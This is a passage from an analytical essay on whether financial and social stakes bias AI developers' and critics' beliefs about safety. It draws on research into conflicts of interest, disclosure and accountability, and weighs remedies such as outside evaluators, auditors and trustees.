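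The error suited the company, because its safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate worry for a company that fears a race, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking who is right.

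Amodei announced the acceleration in an essay a few weeks after the August report, which would fit badly with a plan to hide it. The report may have lagged behind fast-moving events. One error isn't enough to distinguish bad luck from bias, but a series could be. If a company's errors were honest and equally likely to go either way, the chance of five in a row all favouring the company would be 1 in 32.

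On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited a promise that the company had dropped in February. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories. Amodei defended Anthropic's approach as a race to the top in an essay published the same month.

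Comparative bias predicts that Anthropic's staff will trust the company much more than these outsiders do. But the same gap would also arise if the staff know about precautions that outsiders can't see, or if only the company's critics signed. The organisers have interests too, since their director, Dan Hendrycks, has a role at xAI.

### Passive smoking and blood-pressure drugs

In medicine, researchers have compared what experts conclude with who pays them. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other 75. Barnes and Bero also considered each review's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed, but a tie to the industry was the only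 factor clearly associated with finding no harm.

In *Conflict of Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998), Henry Stelfox and colleagues studied a dispute over the safety of drugs prescribed for high blood pressure and chest pain. Research in 1995 had suggested that some of these drugs might cause heart attacks. They classified authors who had written about the controversy as supportive, neutral or critical of the drugs, then asked them about their finances. Among the supportive authors, 96% had financial ties to companies that made the drugs, compared with 60% of the neutral authors and 37% of the critics.

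Both correlations are very strong, but neither shows whether the opinion or the financial tie came first. Money may have changed the authors' minds, but a tobacco company would naturally commission a review from a scientist who already doubted the danger, and a drug company would rather pay a speaker who likes its product. The opinion and the tie might also share a cause. Doctors who generally favour drug treatment might be more likely both to defend a particular drug and to work with the industry. In the drug study, all of the supportive authors had ties to at least one pharmaceutical company, regardless of what it made, compared with 43% of the critics.

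Barnes and Bero adjusted statistically for each review's quality and topic, but that doesn't solve this problem, because they had no record of what each author had believed before taking the industry's money.

The tobacco reviews fit a pattern of denial because people with a stake said there was no harm, whereas AI developers with a stake often warn of harm. Hubinger's tobacco equivalent would be a company scientist who warned that passive smoking kills but thought his employer should keep making cigarettes because other brands were worse. Barnes and Bero classified reviews only by whether they found harm, so they had no reason to look for someone with that view.

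### A study that could settle it

The best way to find out how a stake affects AI developers' beliefs would be to question them before they have one. Researchers could survey everyone who applies for technical jobs at the frontier developers, and again one and three years later. Some applicants would get an offer and others would narrowly miss one. The two groups should start out with similar beliefs, so the later beliefs of those who narrowly missed would show roughly what those who got the job would have believed without it.

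The survey would have to ask comparative questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind builds superintelligence first, and how the total risk would change if one of these companies closed tomorrow. It should also include questions that will be settled soon and in which nobody has a stake, so that the researchers could tell self-serving bias from ordinary overconfidence. Answers would need to be anonymous, because employees might otherwise give the answer their company would like.

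Suppose the people a company hires and the people it narrowly rejects both start out thinking that the company lowers the total risk by 2 points. Three years later, those it hired think it lowers the risk by 7 points, and those it rejected think 3. The job then seems to have added 4 points to the employees' estimate, though part of that could come from knowledge, since employees may have seen good safety work that outsiders haven't. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of money, a company could randomly choose which new employees receive shares and which receive cash of the same value. Both groups of employees would work in the same offices and see the same evidence, so any lasting difference between their beliefs would come from the shares.

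Many rejected applicants would go to work for a rival, so they would be a poor neutral group, but they would allow another comparison. If equally qualified people who began with the same opinions come to trust whichever company hired them, the companies can't all have earned that trust by being the safest.

The study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 3.5 points, which is how far having a side moved people's beliefs in the debating experiments. This assumes that changes in people's risk estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess. More than a thousand employees signed July's petition within a month, so there are enough people to ask. Persuading the companies to cooperate would be harder, since they would be paying for a study that might show their own staff to be biased in their favour.

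## Weighing an interested party's case and reducing the bias

Nobody has yet measured how far a stake shifts AI developers' beliefs, but readers, regulators and the developers' own staff still have to decide how much to trust people who profit from what they say. In an essay of the 1940s, the British writer C. S. Lewis mocked the tempting shortcut of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. Lewis imagined a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. The boy's mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Ezekiel learns that he never has to show that an opponent is wrong.

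Lewis called the habit "Bulverism". It is a form of the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by its origin. Bulver's father was right about triangles, whatever his reason for saying so. Lewis also imagined someone who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. Studying his character won't show whether this is wishful thinking. Somebody has to check the sums, and it is worth asking what led him astray only if they are wrong.

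Anyone can check whether the five premises of the build-first argument would support its conclusion, and can redo its arithmetic, without considering the developer's motives. But the inputs include how dangerous one company's superintelligence would be compared with another's, and outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for that. The developer's motives matter here, just as a house buyer would want to know if the surveyor who called the house sound was also selling it.

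### What a convenient statement is worth

Suppose a company announces that it is the safer one. If the claim is true, there is a 95% chance that the company would make it. If the claim is false, the chance is still 80%, because making it attracts recruits and reassures regulators. A reader who started at even odds should now put the chance that the company is safer at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. All the figures in this comparison are illustrative.

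The announcement is very weak evidence, but it doesn't count against the company. A reader who becomes less confident on hearing it has made Bulver's mistake. Silence would be more informative. The company would keep quiet 5% of the time if it were safer and 20% of the time if it weren't, so silence should lower the reader's estimate that it is safer from 50% to 20%.

Now suppose someone at the company says, "We have no plan yet" for aligning superintelligence. Staff might say this 30% of the time if it is true, since it is embarrassing to admit, and 2% of the time if it is false. A 50% starting probability that it is true then rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or 94%. In one reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger said both that Anthropic was "trying its best" and that it had no such plan. The second remark is much better evidence than the first.

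The 94% figure assumes that people with a good plan deny having one only 2% of the time. They might deny it more often if alarm helps sales, perhaps by making the product seem powerful. If they denied it 15% of the time, the figure would fall to 67%. Many technology executives have played the danger down, which suggests that alarm isn't an obvious way to sell AI, but a reader who thinks it does help sales should give the admission less weight.

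Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose ten employees independently judged whether their company was safer, each with a 95% chance of saying it was if that were true and an 80% chance if it were false. If all ten said it was safer, a 50% probability that they were right would rise to 85%. But people who own the same shares and eat lunch together don't form their opinions independently. If the same thing persuaded all ten, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one employee's opinion.

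### The critics' salaries

Critics of AI developers also have interests. During an online argument, a commenter accused the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that openly wants to speed AI up, of motivated reasoning. Another replied that the logic "cuts both ways". The non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute was paying two such critics, Yudkowsky and Soares, $600,000 and $235,000 a year respectively. The second commenter argued that if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would probably stop and both would lose their jobs. The commenter's point was that accusations of motivated reasoning are too easy to make, not that money had swayed either of them.

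Others answered that these sums are unremarkable in the AI industry. One said that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team starts at $310,000 to $460,000, with probably another $500,000 in equity, and that a founder of Mechanize could become a billionaire. Soares, a former software engineer at Microsoft and Google, could presumably earn more by returning to the industry. Yudkowsky wrote that he had once received a gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice and kept his job. In 2001 he realised that alignment might be a problem, and told a funder who had been paying for a rush to build AI. In the early 2020s he concluded that alignment research wouldn't finish in time, and MIRI mostly shifted to warning the public.

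These replies answer the crudest version of the charge, since people who could earn as much or more elsewhere probably aren't raising the alarm for the salary. They answer the rest of the charge less well. Both of Yudkowsky's changes of mind made him more worried, so they don't show what would happen to his funding if he became less worried. He also has an audience, a reputation and many friendships that rest on this warning, and withdrawing it after two decades would be painful. One of Mechanize's founders argued in the same exchange that social circles influence people's views far more than money does. If so, neither side can show that it is unbiased by disclosing what it earns.

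A warning from MIRI should therefore get the same treatment as reassurance from a developer. Suppose there is a 98% chance that Yudkowsky would warn that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone if that were true, and a 90% chance that he would give the same warning if it weren't. A reader who starts at 50% should then move only to about 52% after hearing him. His reasons may still be excellent, but readers have to examine them and can't rely on his conviction.

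Critics are most believable when they concede something that doesn't help their case. For example, Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and Yudkowsky and Soares vouch that Amodei held his convictions before he had a company to promote.

### Tests for a reader or an employee

An employee can start by imagining a rival making the same argument. If Hana, the invented safety researcher, wouldn't accept the build-first argument from xAI or DeepSeek, she should be able to name a fact that sets her own company apart and that the rival's staff couldn't claim just as easily. "We care more" fails because everybody says it. "We had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back" is much better, since somebody could check it and most companies couldn't say it.

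She can also write down in advance what would make her stop. Her note might say that she will leave if the company releases a model that failed a test she considers essential, if a rival with stricter safeguards takes the lead, or if her team's warnings change no decisions for a year. She could give the note to a friend who thinks she should have left already. Events she didn't foresee may give her a good reason to revise it, but she would then have to explain the change to that friend.

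Finally, a reader can check whether the reasons have changed while the conclusion stayed the same, as happened with many of the scientists at Los Alamos. One such change is weak evidence of bias, because reasons also change when circumstances do. Suppose that when a person's main reason lapses, a fair-minded person keeps the conclusion half the time and a biased one keeps it 95% of the time. If the chance of bias starts at 50%, keeping the conclusion after one lapsed reason raises it to 66%, and keeping it after three raises it to 87%.

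These tests apply to critics too. The commenter who raised MIRI's salaries also complained that its core views dated from about 2005 and hadn't changed when deep learning, a quite different kind of AI from what people expected then, turned out to work. A critic who thinks this complaint is unfair could say in advance which results would reassure them.

### Arguing against yourself

The name-swapping test resembles a method that psychologists have tried in the laboratory. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, suspected that much bias comes from failing to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran one experiment on how people evaluate new evidence about a social issue and another on how people test a first impression of somebody's personality. In the first, they told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged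 a study's methods the same way if its results had supported the other side.

In two experiments with a total of 150 participants, Lord and colleagues found that considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. As with the debaters, trying harder to be fair doesn't bring the missing arguments to mind. The technique works on experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested value influenced experts' estimates less when they listed reasons why it was inappropriate.

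It has also worked on people with a side to defend. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a version of their lawsuit experiment in which some participants had to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. Of their pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

An AI company could ask its staff for the best case that the company should close. They might list weak objections, rebut them and feel reassured. In the lawsuit, participants had a file of facts that favoured the other side. A developer's staff would need something similar, such as a case against the company written by someone who believes it.

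### Answering to somebody

People may also think harder if they know they will have to justify themselves. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their thoughts on capital punishment, a nuclear freeze, affirmative action and university tuition. Some were promised anonymity. Others expected to defend their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position on each issue, and the other half afterwards.

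Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of a question got 1, and someone who saw both but didn't relate them got 3. Among people who hadn't yet taken a position, expecting to face a stranger whose views they didn't know raised the average from 1.56 to 2.05. Among those who had, it lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39, and they used the time to think of reasons why they were right.

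Participants who knew the listener's politics and hadn't yet taken a position shifted their views towards the listener's. On a 7-point scale where higher meant more liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal 5.49 and those expecting a conservative 4.37. These results don't show that anyone became more accurate, since complex thoughts can also be wrong, and even the complexity score of 2.05 is near the bottom of its scale.

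Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large literature on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when the audience is well informed, has unknown views, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask about their reasoning. Tetlock later told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement at all.

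Employees of frontier developers mostly face the wrong kind of accountability. They answer to managers whose views they know, and they have already joined the company they are judging. We expect this to produce conformity. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led people to stress information acceptable to those they answered to over accurate information. Public criticism, such as the November statement calling Anthropic unsafe, comes after employees have joined and from people they may not consider a fair audience, so it may just make them defend the company harder. Even Joe Carlsmith's unusually frank post invited objections only after he had decided to take the job.

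A better time to reduce the bias is before a decision, for example when a company is considering its next large training run. The effort also has to continue through later decisions. *Does accountability always work?* (Roddel, 2021) reports research at the University of Notre Dame on why people who suppress a bias in one decision find it hard to keep doing so in the next.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers compare judging intelligence analysts by their methods with judging them by whether they turn out to be right. Judging methods can lead analysts to put their effort into looking rigorous, while judging results can lead people to manipulate them. When the food company Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose, they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to make earnings rise. Analysts who turn out to be wrong can also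 use what Tetlock and Mellers call the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, that it was wiser to overestimate an enemy than to underestimate one. AI developers who turn out to have overestimated a rival could say the same.

### Confessing an interest

Disclosure is the most popular remedy for a conflict of interest, and it may be the worst that psychologists have tested. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can leave people worse off than no warning. In the main experiment, which Cain's doctoral dissertation describes in detail, 147 students acted as either guessers or advisers. Guessers saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned money for estimating its value accurately. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser to read. Some advisers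 earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and only some of their guessers were told this.

| Average over six jars (true average $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
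| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to mislead someone who "has been warned", and that some exaggerated further because they expected the guesser to discount their advice. Guessers did discount the advice more, but by less than $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses ended up further from the truth.

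One problem with the experiment is that students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice often pushed guesses in the right direction. After disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses missed by more. Cain therefore ran another study with 261 people, using local houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,500. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 when their incentive was secret, and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting.

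Later experiments by other researchers found that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, when clients can punish bad advice, or when professional norms are strong. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Some advisers, for instance, recommended a figure outside a narrow range that they knew contained the true value. Real advisers with a conflict of interest usually believe what they say, so their clients can't catch them in a lie. This is a good point, though Cain is defending his own finding, and the article states that its authors had no conflicts of interest.

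On a question like whether Anthropic lowers the total risk, nobody knows even the rough range of the true value, so developers resemble Cain's advisers more than those in the later experiments. When a developer says "I own shares in this company", readers learn to discount the developer's claim, but not by how much. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was far too high or too low. Warning them that somebody had chosen the figure to mislead them did not detectably reduce its influence.

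Disclosure is still necessary, because readers can't allow for an interest they don't know about. But changing the incentive reduced bias far more than disclosing it did in the coin experiment, where advisers who gained from accuracy gave advice within a dollar of what they privately believed (first column). Changing incentives isn't a complete remedy, since advisers paid a flat fee in Moore and colleagues' study still favoured their clients.

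### Who can check which belief

AI companies have begun to adopt arrangements that resemble these remedies, and each suits a different belief.

| Arrangement | Belief it can test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case with outside challengers | This model is safe enough to release | Whether the company should be building such models |
| Embedded evaluators | We do what we say we do about safety | Whether that is enough |
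| Outside auditors | Our internal controls meet the standard | Whether the standard is strict enough |
| Trustees without stock | The company still serves its mission | Anything the company doesn't tell them |
| Whistleblower protection | Nobody here is sitting on bad news | Things that no employee knows |

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, for a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, assume that developers have blind spots about their own systems and recommend that people from outside the company look for flaws in the reasoning, which would make those people responsible for considering the opposite.

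Writing the argument down also helps a reader see how confident they must be in each part of it. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of one safety case. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a reader would need to be 99.3% confident in each component. If they were 95% confident in each, their confidence in the whole would fall to 70%. These figures assume that the components are independent and that all of them must hold. Confidence would fall less in a case with several separate lines of support.

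No developer appears to have published a case of this kind for its own existence. The build-first argument has five premises, and someone who is 90% sure of each should be only 59% sure that all five are true, if the doubts are independent. A founder who feels certain of the conclusion has probably never combined the probabilities of the premises.

Embedded evaluators have deeper access to a company. In his September essay Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. Amodei wrote that the work had begun by November, and he proposed that legislation require both auditing and embedded evaluators. Until it does, a company can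 ask its evaluators to leave, which a bank can't do with its regulator.

METR's work shows how far this kind of scrutiny has come. The organisation once felt it had to explain, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. For a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR saw unredacted internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. In its 2026 review, METR contradicted Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up the company's work, which is the best sign so far that such a reviewer can disagree with the company it reviews.

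Evaluators also have interests that could bias them. They have a reason to soften criticism because they depend on companies for access, and a reason to find risks because they depend on funders who think AI risk matters. In August 2026, the evaluator METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. These pressures push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

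Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed under the White House accord of September 2026 to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will face the same conflict of interest as the accountants in Moore and colleagues' experiment. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let a government body assign the auditors.

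Trustees who hold no stock, like those of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, are the only people on this list with both the standing to ask whether the company should stop and some power to act on the answer. They lack the most obvious financial motive to say no, but they may come to share the company's views because they work with its people and get most of their information from them. They would be more useful if they heard regularly from someone whose job was to argue for stopping.

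Whistleblower protection helps by making it less risky for employees to report bad news. Tetlock and Mellers compare it to rewarding analysts who take an unpopular position and turn out to be right, because even well-run organisations often suppress dissent. If employees can speak without losing their equity and none of them does, outsiders also have better reason to believe that nothing is badly wrong.

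None of these people can test the belief that a rival would be worse. An auditor at Anthropic can find out whether Anthropic ran the tests it promised, but not what OpenAI or DeepSeek would do with the lead if Anthropic closed. Common standards would help a little, because auditors could then compare what the six companies do now, but the comparison would exclude Chinese developers and wouldn't show how any company would behave in the future.

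Developers could test their opinion of rivals with short-term forecasts. Staff might predict privately whether each competitor will delay a release after a failed test, publish its risk report on time or keep a particular promise within six months. An outside body could hold the predictions and score them. If employees expected rivals to break 12 promises out of 20 and the rivals broke 6, while neutral forecasters came close to the right number, the staff would have evidence that they judge rivals too harshly. Satellite photographs similarly showed how far the Air Force had overestimated the Soviet missile force.
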